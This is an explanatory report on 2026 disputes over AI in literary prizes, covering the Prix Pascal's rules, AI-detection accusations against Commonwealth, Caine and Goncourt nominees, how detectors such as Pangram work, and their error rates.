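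The organisers' site, Prix Pascal (2026), asks for three things at once:

- A "seed" of about 4,000 characters that sets out the idea, in any form from a single word to a screenplay.
- An anonymous manuscript in French of around 300,000 characters, or some 50,000 words.
- A technical file that names the language model and gives the agents or the prompt. An agent in this sense is a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps, such as planning, drafting and revising.

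Entrants may use any language model, and the jury cannot reject a book because of which model its author used. If the author agrees, the organisers will publish the winning seed. Unlike the Hoshi award, this prize does not let an AI enter through a guardian, but it is open to companies as well as people, so the maker of a novel-writing system could submit its own product's work.

The conditions on the site set no minimum for the machine's share. An author who wrote a whole novel and asked a model only to name a disease might qualify, just as Shamizui qualified for Nikkei's count. Entrants could also cheat by writing a novel alone and inventing a technical file for it. The organisers could rerun the declared prompt, but a model usually produces a different text each time. A full record of the exchanges with the model would be better evidence than a prompt and would also show what the author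 rejected.

The organisers changed some of the rules during the first week. On 21 October the rules on the Prix Pascal site required an unpublished manuscript. Four days later they allowed self-published books, including those on Amazon, and excluded only books from traditional publishers. The founders spoke of an unpublished work of fiction in their launch statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026), but the later version of the site also allows essays, biographies and memoirs.

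The prize had no jury when it launched. Its site promises an unspecified sum of money, help with publication, and publicity. It says five writers, critics, publishers, philosophers or journalists will choose the winner, with the president's vote deciding a tie. The jurors' names were due in early November, but the organisers do not appear to have announced a jury or a winner by early December 2026.

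The timetable gives the jury little time to read. Entries were due to close at the end of November. According to the site, the jury would choose ten finalists at about the same time and a winner in early December, but the founders told the news agency AFP that the ceremony would be in mid-December. Even with the later date, each juror would have about two weeks to read the finalists' half a million words, on top of any reading needed to select them.

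### Was it the first?

The founders claimed that theirs was the first literary prize for books written with AI. That may be true for whole books, but a prize reserved for writing with AI was not new in 2026. Japan's AI Noberisuto prize, which is for short pieces and poems, is four years older.

Other contests had also allowed AI without requiring it. One at the University of California, Santa Barbara, accepted work by people, by machines and by both together, and gave Ruei-Jie Chang first prize for "Stargazers" in 2024. According to Yu, every entrant had to document how they produced the work. That seems fairer than asking only AI users for an account, because a claim to have written alone needs just as much support.

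Promoters of the AI Noberisuto prize say that the tool makes writing more democratic, and offer beginners the prospect of becoming professionals. Shabelnyk argues that the anonymous winners never fully become professionals, and that it is unclear whom or what the award honours. The Prix Pascal is less open to this criticism, since it is not tied to one company's product and its founders intend to publicise the winner. But they also want to promote a technology. In their manifesto they point out that France has both a great literature and its own AI industry, and complain that the country has so far done nothing with the combination.

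### A prize for writers

Katie Dancey-Downs calls the Prix Pascal a "dispiriting provocation" in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, a November 2026 article in the British magazine *Prospect*. She writes that someone can put a prompt into ChatGPT and win help getting the result into print. She calls it a strange reversal that entrants must submit their prompts and process, because this evidence will show that a machine did the writing. She thinks the prize is especially badly timed because writers are organising against machine-made novels and other authors are accused of passing off generated prose as their own.

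In the Prix Pascal manifesto, the founders agree that a machine's ability to write a text is no longer remarkable and "proves nothing", and say that the prize does not reward it. They want a work whose purpose is to teach its readers something, warn them or help with an ecological, social or ethical problem. The jury is then to apply two criteria. The first is creativity, meaning a form, voice or construction that nothing before it had led readers to expect. The second is a new method, which the author must describe precisely enough for someone else to use and modify.

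The founders argue that both criteria concern the work's conception. Machines' abilities change from year to year, but authors remain responsible for their decisions. So the jury should judge the form and constraints the author chose and the order the author imposed on the material.

This is a reasonable account of how someone can be the author of a book without composing its sentences. It fits Stephen Marche, who planned *Death of an Author* in detail and could say what each passage was for. It also answers the objection that anyone could win with a single prompt, if the jury follows it. But according to the site, the jury will also assess aesthetic, narrative and stylistic quality. If a model wrote the prose, a juror who admires the style may be admiring something the author didn't choose. The juror could try to ignore the style, but it is hard to imagine enjoying a novel apart from its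 sentences.

The seed, which is about a seventy-fifth of the manuscript's length, might help a jury separate the two contributions. A juror could compare it with the manuscript to see how much of a surprising plot was there from the start. But much of an author's work may come later, in rejecting drafts and changing direction, and neither a seed nor a prompt necessarily records any of it. A single word is an acceptable seed, and a juror couldn't tell from it whether the author spent a year revising the book or an afternoon generating it.

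The founders' second argument is about who gets to write. Command of written language depends on schooling, free time and the language a person speaks at home, and illness or disability can take it away. Imagination isn't distributed in the same way. They hold that a writer using AI must still give the work form, but does so by conceiving and directing it and by choosing what to keep or reject. This argument is close to Elisa Shupe's case to the US Copyright Office, and it is the best reason for having such a prize. Dancey-Downs's objection has little force against an entrant who has a story to tell, cannot easily write it down and says openly how the book was made. But the entry conditions don't favour such people over a practised novelist or a software company.

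Whether the prize harms other writers depends partly on competition. A novelist who loses the Goncourt to a generated book that its author presented as human work has a clear grievance. If all of a prize's entrants declare their use of AI, they don't deceive anyone in this way. Dancey-Downs could still say that prizes bring respectability as well as money, and that a separate prize may help generated books compete for readers and publishers elsewhere.

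She also objects that AI companies have trained their models on stolen books. This objection applies however well a novel is conceived, so an argument about conception does not answer it. The founders want France's "cultural exception", the principle that the market alone should not decide what happens to works of art, to cover works made with AI. They note that French law does not yet specify who owns such works. But their manifesto contains nothing about consent or payment for the writers whose books the models were trained on.

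## Accused winners who kept their awards: the Commonwealth and Caine prizes in 2026

Entrants to the Prix Pascal have to declare how they used AI, but entrants to the Commonwealth Short Story Prize only have to confirm that a story is their own original work, and the organisers trust them. In May 2026 critics, relying largely on an AI detector called Pangram, accused winners of the Commonwealth prize of submitting stories written by a language model. In October a magazine made a similar accusation against the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing. The writers denied the accusations. Both organisers investigated, found in the writers' favour and let the awards stand.

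### "The Serpent in the Grove"

The Commonwealth Foundation's prize for unpublished short fiction is free to enter, and the judges do not know whose work they are reading. According to the foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026), the competition attracted 7,806 entries, the second-highest total in its history. Readers and judges chose a shortlist of 25 and then five regional winners: Lisa-Anne Julien of South Africa, Sharon Aruparayil of India, John Edward DeMicoli of Malta, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago, and Holly Ann Miller of New Zealand.

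In Nazir's story, "The Serpent in the Grove", a poor Trinidadian farmer becomes obsessed with a woman who works in the village rum shack. He plans to trick his young wife into falling down a well in a hidden grove, but the plan fails. Sharma Taylor, the judge for the Caribbean, called the language "sublime" and admired how it turned the grove into a living presence.

*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) recounts that the British literary magazine Granta had published the regional winners on its website since 2012, and did so for the last time on 12 May. According to Scroll.in, the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi almost at once pointed to passages in Nazir's story as typical of ChatGPT. Pangram then scored the story as 100% AI-generated.

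Suspicion soon spread to other winners. Kejera reports that somebody ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram, without the writers' express permission, and that it flagged at least some AI use in stories by Nazir and two other writers. *Literary Prizewinners Are Facing AI Allegations. It Feels Like the New Normal*, an automated summary of a *Wired* article, names the other two as DeMicoli and Aruparayil. Pangram labelled DeMicoli's story fully AI-generated, Aruparayil's partly AI-generated, and Julien's and Miller's fully human-written.

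Some of the other evidence was poor. UnHerd reported that Aruparayil's Instagram account was five weeks old and that sentences on her LinkedIn profile often began in lower case, while her story was flawlessly grammatical and full of semicolons. But plenty of people open new accounts, and most writers punctuate a competition story more carefully than a profile. UnHerd also remarked that Nazir's and DeMicoli's stories relied on personification. The judges had noticed this too and liked it, and one quoted DeMicoli's phrase "limestone remembered" with approval. Kejera mentions that Nazir had publicly praised language models, which gave people a reason to ask him about the story but isn't evidence of how he wrote it.

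All the shortlisted writers told the Foundation that they had not used AI. In The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*, Aruparayil said that her story "has had only human hands and eyes on it" and that she had sent the Foundation material to show how it developed. She asked how she was supposed to trust readers who could not trust themselves. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Nazir also insisted that his story was his own. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* reports that he described writing six or seven drafts with the help of speech-to-text on his phone.

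### What Granta and the Foundation did

Granta had no part in choosing the winners or the jury, but its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, had to decide what to do about their stories. In a statement that May, Rausing (2026) described showing Nazir's story to Claude and asking whether it was AI-generated. Claude replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", and that a human core was most likely to be found in a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land. Rausing wrote that perhaps nobody would ever know, and kept the stories online until the Foundation reached a conclusion.

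Claude's reply to the question of whether AI wrote the story deserves very little weight, because a general chatbot produces a plausible answer to whatever a user asks. Rausing gave no figures for how often such answers are correct. She also said the accusations themselves might reflect AI bias.

On 19 May, the Foundation's director-general, Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* why the judges did not use detectors. The prize is for unpublished work, and giving entries to a detection company would raise "significant concerns surrounding consent and artistic ownership". Entrants had agreed to let readers and judges see their stories, which is different from giving a software firm a copy. Farook added that detectors are fallible, and that the prize had to operate on trust until there was a reliable method suited to unpublished fiction.

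This is a good reason not to upload 7,806 manuscripts without asking, but a much weaker reason not to upload the five winning stories. Anybody could read those on Granta's website, and the Foundation could easily have asked their authors for permission. The organisers could also make consent a condition of entry in future. But the Foundation would have learned little from another Pangram check of the winning stories, since Pangram's results were already public.

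The Commonwealth Foundation spent a month looking at how the writers had worked. Farook (2026) announced the result on 22 June in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*. Staff had held detailed discussions with all five regional winners, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. The Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories".

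The finding is clear, but outsiders can do little to check it. The announcement doesn't describe any of the drafts or explain what the evidence showed about each story. The Foundation was also investigating its own prize, and it had already said on 19 May that it had confirmed the writers' assurances. These problems don't make the finding wrong, but people who already distrusted the Foundation had no new evidence to examine.

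Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported that Nazir became the overall winner on 30 June. He said the story began in his childhood, when he walked to school past rum shops full of cane workers and heard their arguments and laughter. Granta had meanwhile withdrawn, when the board of its trust decided in June to end the magazine's external publishing partnerships. The Foundation replied that it respected the decision but remained confident in its review. The Foundation also postponed the opening of the 2027 competition from autumn to January to strengthen its safeguards, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns*.

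### How an AI detector works

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model and record the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens, the usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = P(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

A text's perplexity is 4 if the model gives each token a probability of one in four, and 50 if it gives each token one in fifty. Language models mostly choose likely tokens, so their prose tends to have low perplexity, and the detector flags text with perplexity below a threshold.

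People write predictable prose too. Someone working in a second language may rely on common words and safe constructions. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test through seven detectors, which on average wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-generated. Famous texts can cause the same error. A model trained on many copies of Wordsworth's stanza can easily predict every word, so a detector that relies on predictability may well attribute the poem to a machine.

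Pangram, by contrast, is a classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples of human and machine writing. In a 2024 technical report, Pangram's founders, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, describe pairing human texts with "synthetic mirrors". The mirror of a 500-word review of a Thai restaurant, for example, is a review of similar length on the same subject written by a language model. The network can't separate the pair by topic or length, so it has to learn differences in the writing. The developers then ran the trained network over a large pool of human texts, collected the ones it wrongly flagged as machine-written, made mirrors of those and trained it again.

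The software scores a long text in passages, so 100% means that it classified every passage as AI-generated. Readers can easily mistake this for a 100% probability that the accusation is true. The score also doesn't measure how much a person contributed to the story. Stephen Marche could have got a very high score for *Death of an Author* even though he decided what happened in every scene.

A detector also differs from a plagiarism checker, which can show the earlier text for everyone to compare. A generated story usually has no original, so a writer who disputes the detector's score needs some other kind of evidence.

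### How often Pangram and expert readers are wrong

A false positive is a human-written text that a detector labels as AI-generated, and a false negative is an AI-generated text that it labels as human. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago measured how often Pangram, two other commercial detectors and an open-source detector made each error. Pangram's error rates were close to zero across different genres, lengths and language models. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing a lot of generated text. The company's own figure for its false positive rate is about one in 10,000.

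A 2026 study by researchers at the Free University of Brussels tested Pangram and two other AI detectors on English prose by non-native speakers. None of the detectors wrongly flagged any of it as AI-generated, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). The researchers still advised using such tools only as a first sign that something needs investigating.

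Detectors can miss AI-generated text. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had language models imitate well-known authors. Detectors flagged 97% of the passages when the models worked from ordinary prompts, but only 3% when the researchers had first fine-tuned a model on the author's books. A clean score is therefore weaker evidence of human authorship than it may seem, at least when the writer has the skill and money to fine-tune a model.

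Some people are also very good at detecting AI writing. In another 2025 study, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer gave 300 non-fiction articles to five people who often used language models for writing. The group's majority verdict was wrong on only one article. People who seldom used such models did little better than guessing. Russell has since become a research scientist at Pangram. The result gives some support to critics who say they can recognise machine prose, but it came from a panel reading journalism. A single reader who looks for signs of AI in a literary story after hearing an accusation is much less reliable.

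The most relevant test for these disputes is Pangram's record on earlier prizewinners. It labelled all 25 previous Caine winners as human. Scroll.in quotes Russell as saying that none of the Commonwealth winners from before 2025, about 65 more stories, appeared to be machine-written. A detector that wrongly flagged one human story in a hundred would still have a 40% chance of flagging none of these 90. The record therefore shows that errors on such stories are uncommon, but 90 stories are too few to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.01%. Some of the stories had also been online for years, and Pangram may have been trained on them as examples of human writing.

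### 7,806 stories and one accused writer

The difference between those two rates would matter a great deal if the Foundation screened every entry. If 5% of the 7,806 stories were AI-written and the detector caught 95% of them, it would flag 371 of the 390 generated stories. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also wrongly flag about 74 of the 7,416 stories written by people, or one in six of all the stories it flagged. With a rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about one.

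The proportions also depend on how common cheating is, which nobody knows. If only 0.5% of the entries were AI-written, the detector would catch 37 of them. At a 1% false positive rate it would also flag 78 honest writers, so two-thirds of the people it flagged would be innocent.

Even at the lower rate, the score can't settle an individual case. The organisers would have a list of about 372 names that included one honest writer, and they couldn't identify that writer from the score. Running the same story through the same software again wouldn't help, because whatever caused the first mistake would probably cause it again.

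If the organisers know only that 5% of entries are AI-written, the odds are 19 to 1 that a given entrant wrote their own story. A flag from a detector multiplies the odds that a machine wrote it by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. With a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, this factor is 95, and the odds become 5 to 1 that a machine wrote the story. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the factor is 9,500, and the odds become 500 to 1. Other evidence can move the odds in either direction.

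Suppose the entrant then produces drafts that are 100 times more likely to exist if a person composed the story than if AI did. The odds return to 20 to 1 in the entrant's favour in the first case, but in the second they are still against the entrant, at 5 to 1. Two fair-minded people could agree about the score and the drafts but disagree about whether the entrant wrote the story, because they differ over how often the detector fails on stories like this one. The figure of 100 for the drafts is also invented, and no one has measured the real one.

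### "The Blue Fighter"

The Caine Prize is worth £10,000 and goes to a story that has already appeared in print or online. In early October 2026 it went to Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe for "The Blue Fighter", which The Shallow Tales Review had published in 2025. In the story, a father quits his civil service job and spends the family's money on exotic fish while hyperinflation ruins the country.

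On 11 October *The Atlantic* published an article in which the journalist Vauhini Vara suggested that a language model had written Kundizeza's story. Vara had also used Pangram on "The Serpent in the Grove" for an essay there in May. This time Pangram flagged all of the text except an excerpt from another author's poem, according to an Associated Press report, WGAU's *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026). The exception suggests that Pangram was responding to something in Kundizeza's prose and not flagging the whole file indiscriminately. But verse differs from prose, so a detector that misjudged his style could still classify a poem correctly.

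Vara cited the story's style as well as the software's result. She told the BBC that the story was full of metaphors and of a particular kind of contrast, such as "Not with anger, but with the quiet resignation" of the mother. Models overuse this pattern, but people used it long before models existed. T. S. Eliot wrote in 1925 that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". Vara's point was about how often the pattern occurred, which is a better clue than a single example, but she would need to compare its frequency with that in human stories of the same kind. She had also found a 2021 story by Kundizeza that Pangram labelled human. Its tone seemed to her so different that another person might have written it.

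Kundizeza replied that writers do not work from a single template and can improve a lot in five years. He denied using AI and said he had records of how the story developed. At an event in Ghana in 2025, he had heard the South African poet Vangile Gantsho read a poem about her father's obsession with building fish tanks. He combined the poem with memories of his own father, an accountant who gave up his job to grow tomatoes.

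Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, objected to the speed of the accusation. *The Atlantic* had contacted her on a Friday and published the article that Sunday, which allowed time to get a denial from the writer but hardly enough to study drafts. She told the BBC that she didn't oppose using AI to check entries, only using it "as a final arbiter". In its defence, the magazine told NPR that one of the most accurate detectors had classed this story as almost entirely AI and all 25 earlier winners as human. It thought the public interest justified raising "the possibility that the Pangram analysis is correct". The article's headline was less careful, saying that another prizewinner "seems to be AI".

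The Caine Prize opened a review on the day the article appeared and announced the outcome on 11 November. Its interim director, Susi Owusu, led the review, which included interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review. An independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts. Four Word documents predated the final submission and represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza had begun with the idea in April 2025 and finished the story in June, after much communication with the poet who inspired it. He and the magazine supplied documents showing how the story developed.

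The review "found no evidence that the story was produced using generative AI". The trustees confirmed the award and declared the matter closed. Starting in 2027, the prize will ask for declarations about AI. In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (5 December 2026), Kundizeza called the decision a "small measure of vindication" but said some people still believed the Pangram score.

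### What drafts can show

Both reviews relied on process evidence, meaning drafts, notes, timestamps and file metadata that show how someone wrote a text. Word records when a document was created and last saved, along with its total editing time. It can also tag the text from each editing session with a different random number, which may let an investigator tell whether a paragraph was written over several sessions or added in one. The Caine Prize has not specified which of these its investigator examined. If the 27 hours came from Word's total, that would explain the words "up to", since the total can include time when the document was open but the author wasn't working on it.

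Suppose a writer's first draft is about a father who keeps chickens. In the second draft he keeps fish instead, the third adds a sister the story doesn't need, and the fourth removes her and has a new ending. These drafts would be hard to explain if the writer had simply asked an AI for a complete story and submitted the result. They would also show the writer making the kind of decisions that give a person a claim to be the author, whatever tools were involved.

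But a history like this doesn't prove where the sentences came from. The writer could have asked a model for each draft in turn, or copied out generated text by hand over several evenings. An accused writer could also ask a model to turn a finished story into rougher versions and then change the file dates, which is easy to do.

Records that somebody else holds are more trustworthy for this reason. If a writer emailed a poet about fish tanks in April and sent a magazine the manuscript in June, the poet and the magazine will also have copies of those messages. The Caine review had evidence of this kind, which is stronger than four files from one computer. Messages about the inspiration for a story are still better evidence about its idea than about who worded it.

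Interviews have a similar weakness. A person who can explain why the scenes come in that order and what was cut has clearly thought hard about the story, which is good evidence that they meant it. But a writer who had spent weeks directing a model might explain these things equally well.

Honest writers can also have few drafts to show, because some overwrite the same file every day or throw away their notebooks. Nazir says he dictates to his phone, and dictated text may enter a document in large blocks, which could look much like pasting in a computer record. A prize that required drafts from everyone would favour tidy people, and it would punish some innocent writers if it treated missing drafts as proof of cheating.

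The Caine Prize worded its conclusion more carefully than the Foundation did. It reported "no evidence" of AI use, which a search of drafts and metadata can establish. The Foundation said AI "was not used", a stronger claim that has to rest partly on confidence in the writers. That confidence may be entirely reasonable after long conversations with them, but other people can't inspect it. The detector's results are easier to check, because anyone can put a published story through Pangram, while only the organisers and their investigator have seen the drafts.

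Neither review could rule out small uses of AI, such as asking a model for a title, but these would hardly matter to the accusation.

### Whether suspicion falls unfairly

Many of the writers accused in 2026 of using AI were Black, including Thélyson Orélien, whose novel the Goncourt jury removed from its longlist in September. Wakatama told NPR that this was racism, and that publishing had always had ways of policing Black writers' humanity and intelligence. The Zimbabwean novelist Joe Ruzvidzo called it "literary stop-and-frisk", after the American police practice of stopping and searching people in the street, mostly Black and Latino men.

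The charge is partly about the software. Kundizeza told the Associated Press that AI is "in certain ways biased against us", and Kejera cites the Stanford findings as evidence that detectors discriminate against non-standard English. People who trust Pangram reply that those findings predate it, and that newer tests such as the one in Brussels found no such errors. Pangram's record on earlier prizewinners is also strong evidence in its favour. If it wrongly flagged even one in ten stories by African, Caribbean and other Commonwealth writers, it would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of passing 90 of them without a mistake.

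Pangram is therefore unlikely to flag prose as machine-written simply because it is in postcolonial English. A narrower bias is harder to rule out, because tests on non-native speakers don't necessarily cover people in Trinidad or Zimbabwe who have spoken a local variety of English all their lives, or literary prose that mixes that variety with a formal register. Human style may also be changing. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that words ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve", became more common in people's spoken English after its release. Writers who read a lot of machine prose could pick up its habits without using a model to write. The clean scores of stories from 2012 can't rule this out, because those stories were written before ChatGPT existed.

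A more serious part of the charge concerns who gets tested. A detector that is equally accurate for everyone can still produce unequal accusations if one group is tested more. If it wrongly flags one story in a thousand, and journalists test 5,000 stories by African writers and 500 by Americans, it will falsely implicate about five African writers, ten times the expected number of Americans. Checking every past winner of the Caine Prize is a sensible way to test Pangram, but a search confined to a prize for African writing can only expose African writers. This objection holds however accurate the detector is, but an editor could answer it by checking the winners of comparable American and British prizes in the same way and publishing all the results.

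Critics' own readings can be unfair too. Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn't Actually the AI* complains that people discussing Nazir's story lumped real traits of machine prose together with phrases and ideas that were merely unfamiliar to them. Kejera notes that part of the supporting evidence in the Caine case was stereotypes about African life that are common among outsiders. A model trained largely on outsiders' writing might well reproduce these stereotypes, but so might a human writer. A detail that looks like a stereotype to a foreign critic may also come from the writer's own family, as the father's abandoned career partly did for Kundizeza.

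Some commentators even suggested that prizes reward a postcolonial formula so predictable that a bot could follow it. Kejera, whose own story made the Commonwealth shortlist in 2020, tested this by rereading every winner since 2012 and found similarities. Most were literary fiction with little plot, in which characters stop to reflect or yearn for someone far away, and the stories tended to make their point clear within two paragraphs. Kejera attributes this early clarity to first readers, often volunteers, who have hundreds of stories to read and prefer ones they can judge quickly.

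But the winners also included a story that runs backwards from an opium addict's suicide in Singapore, one about a bird that takes the form of a woman, and one set in a future dystopia. Kejera concluded that they echoed one another without following a formula. This is the judgement of one informed reader who admits to a personal stake in the answer. It still offers an ordinary explanation for why prizewinning stories might resemble each other, which a critic should consider before treating a resemblance as a sign of AI.

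Vara accepts that no detector will be right every time, and told the BBC that Wakatama's wariness of Silicon Valley was "well founded and reasonable". The Authors Guild, which represents professional writers in the United States, warns against accusing anyone on a detector's result alone. A publication following that advice would ask the writer for drafts, and allow time to find them, before naming anyone. The investigation in Kundizeza's case began on the day *The Atlantic* published the accusation and took a month.

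## The Goncourt of 2026: one novel removed, one winner who used ChatGPT

The Caine Prize spent a month on its review before confirming Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza's award. In France, the Prix Goncourt jury dropped a novel from its longlist within about two weeks of an anonymous accusation that AI had written it. Less than six weeks later, the same jury gave the prize to a writer who then said on the radio that one sentence in his book came from ChatGPT.

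The Académie Goncourt, a society of writers, awards the prize each November for "the best and most imaginative prose work of the year", according to Murua's *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (2026). In 2026 the Academy cut a longlist of sixteen novels to eight and then to four, and nine of its members voted on the winner at Drouant, a restaurant in Paris. The 2023 winner, Jean-Baptiste Andrea's *Veiller sur elle*, sold nearly 630,000 copies, according to the Paris guide Sortiraparis. School pupils, prisoners and students abroad award their own versions of the prize from the Academy's selection, so many people start reading the longlisted novels well before the Academy chooses a winner.

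### The accusation against Thélyson Orélien

The Centre national du livre (2026) published the longlist for the prisoners' prize on 2 September, and it includes both novels in this dispute. Grasset was the French publisher of Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), and Flammarion published Philippe Jaenada's *L'inconnue du quai de Javel* ("The Unknown Woman of the Quai de Javel").

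Orélien was born in Gonaïves, Haiti, and lives in Quebec. His first novel, which draws on his own life, follows someone's hard journey from a Haiti overrun by gangs through several countries to Canada. The Quebec publisher Boréal published it first, and it was the firm's greatest success since its founding in 1963, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien nominated for the 2026 Goncourt Prize* (2026). Publishers in some twenty countries had bought the rights. Grasset reportedly paid €300,000 for the French rights, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*.

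In mid-September an anonymous account on X, "Balance ton Claude" (roughly, "Denounce your Claude"), accused Orélien of using AI to write the book. He denied it, telling the newspaper *Libération* that he was angry, not sad, and asking why he would turn to a machine when he had always loved writing. He said he and both his publishers were compiling a file to prove that he had written the novel himself. He also linked the attacks to racism he had faced since arriving in France, and called the campaign an attempt to silence him. Both publishers publicly defended him, and Grasset expressed its "absolute trust" in him.

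Then journalists found problems in his earlier work. On 23 September the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* reported that a column Orélien published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of an article published a few days earlier in *The Philippine Star*. Radio-Canada found that a novella of his, which won an audience prize in 2010, contained phrases from *Le matin des magiciens*, a 1960 French book by Louis Pauwels and Jacques Bergier. Anyone can check these findings against the originals, but neither concerns the longlisted novel.

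On 24 September the Academy was still keeping the novel on its list and asking the author for an explanation, according to Qué!'s *El Goncourt mantiene como finalista a una novela de IA* (2026). It removed the book the next day.

### The Academy's two grounds

In its statement, which Murua quotes, the Academy gave two reasons. One was plagiarism that Orélien had committed "over time" and that had just come to light. The other was that analyses by several reliable researchers and journalists agreed that the novel was "in all likelihood largely the product of Artificial Intelligence". The Academy wanted to protect the integrity of the prize, whose purpose is to honour literature by men and women. It also wanted to make clear, above all to the pupils, prisoners and foreign students who take part in the related prizes, that it did not endorse "in any way the creation of texts generated with the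 help of AI".

One member, the novelist and essayist Pascal Bruckner, said publicly that he opposed the removal. Orélien declined to discuss the accusations or the decision and told a reporter that he wanted to concentrate on his health.

The plagiarism is relevant to whether the Academy could trust him. The Goncourt jury cannot watch a novelist at work, so it depends on the writer's word, and a writer who has passed off a translated article as his own column is harder to believe. However, the column was thirteen years old and the novella sixteen. Someone who copied as a beginner may still have written a novel honestly, and copying a newspaper article is not evidence of using a language model. Because the Academy gave both reasons together, we also cannot know whether it would have acted on either one alone.

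There is more doubt about the evidence for AI. AFP wrote at the time that nobody had conclusively established the use of AI and that different detection tools had produced different results. A month later, the Academy's president, the novelist Philippe Claudel, defended the decision in a radio interview on 23 October, published as RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). He said that everything pointed the same way, whichever detector people used. Both accounts could be true if every tool flagged some of the novel but the tools disagreed about how much. In that case, the results would support the suspicion of AI use better than the word "largely".

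Agreement between detectors is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag one human-written novel in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag the same human-written novel only once in 10,000. But developers train detectors on similar examples of machine prose, so a human style that misleads one may well mislead the other. If the second detector flags half the human-written novels that the first wrongly flags, both will flag one in 200. The Free University of Brussels test that found no false positives in non-native prose also used English texts, so it gives only limited reassurance about a novel in French by a writer from Haiti.

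The Academy could have avoided making a finding by waiting until 6 October, when it was due to cut the list from sixteen novels to eight and did not have to explain why any book was missing. Orélien would have had another eleven days to produce his file, and if the members still had doubts, they could have left him out without accusing him of anything. But school pupils and prisoners were already reading the longlist, and might have voted for a book the Academy no longer believed in. That is a fair reason for acting quickly, but acting early also made the decision more serious for Orélien. The Academy removed his novel and told the public that he had probably not written most of it, before he had shown anyone outside his publishers how he wrote it.

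### What Boréal found in the files

Boréal had already suspended its promotion of the novel in Canada when the Academy acted, but still stood by the book, according to Boursorama's *Thélyson Orélien sorti de la sélection du Goncourt après les accusations* (2026). On 21 October, Boréal announced that it was ending its collaboration with Orélien, would not reprint the novel and would publish no more of his books. In the announcement, quoted in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), the firm said that new information, confirmed over the previous few days, indicated that AI had played a part in "the writing process", although Orélien had repeatedly assured it that he had never used AI to create the novel.

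Fabris reports in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (2026) that the new information was traces of AI in the metadata of the novel's files. In *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*, Legouge (2026) points out that these traces are an important advance on a detector score but still do not establish what the AI did.

Metadata can link a file to a piece of software without recording what the writer used it for. A document exported from a chatbot may contain the name of the program that built the file, and a writing assistant may leave tags in a document it has edited. The traces might be similar whether a novelist asked the tool to format a manuscript, correct its commas, summarise a chapter for the publisher or write the chapter. Only the last would support the Academy's conclusion that the novel was largely a machine's work.

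It also matters which files contained the traces. According to a La Télé headline, Orélien admits plagiarism but denies using AI for the novel. More precisely, he maintains that AI created none of its sentences. He acknowledges using AI for historical research, according to AFP, whose account Schwartz repeats in *Philippe Jaenada dévoile les trois usages de ChatGPT dans son Goncourt* (2026). Traces in a page of notes on Haitian history would therefore fit his account. Traces in successive drafts of a chapter would be much harder for him to explain, and harder still if whole scenes had first appeared in a file exported from a chatbot.

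Boréal could be right to end the relationship even if Orélien is telling the truth about the sentences. A publisher that has publicly defended a writer, relying on the writer's repeated assurances, has a real complaint if those assurances turn out to be incomplete. Whether they were incomplete depends partly on what each side meant by "creating" a novel. Orélien may have meant composing it, while Boréal may have included the research. So a publisher can lose trust in a writer without concluding that the writer was not the author.

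Boréal's conclusion still deserves more weight than an outsider's suspicion. The firm had access to working files that Orélien's critics had not seen, and it had strong reasons to accept any innocent explanation because it was giving up the most successful book in its history. But by October it also had a reason to distance itself from the scandal. The Caine review gave the number of drafts and an estimate of the hours spent on them. Comparable details about Orélien's files would let readers judge whether the traces came from research, correction or the composition of the text.

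### Philippe Jaenada's three uses of ChatGPT

On 3 November the Academy gave the Goncourt to Jaenada in the first round of voting, by six votes to three for Sylvain Prudhomme's *De l'autre côté du lac*. *L'inconnue du quai de Javel* reopens the unsolved murder of Louise Cansot, a 29-year-old from Brittany who had become a model in Paris. Her body was found beside the Seine in September 1949. Jaenada investigates in the first person, using archives and visits to places she knew, and digresses about his own life, as he had in several earlier books about criminal cases.

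The next morning, in an interview on the radio station France Inter, he described three ways in which he had used ChatGPT:

- He put a sentence written by ChatGPT into the book "to play with the readers", and left them to find it. He has not revealed what it says or where it is.
- He made fun of an answer about a technical detail that he considered absurd.
- He got some real help from it with technical research.

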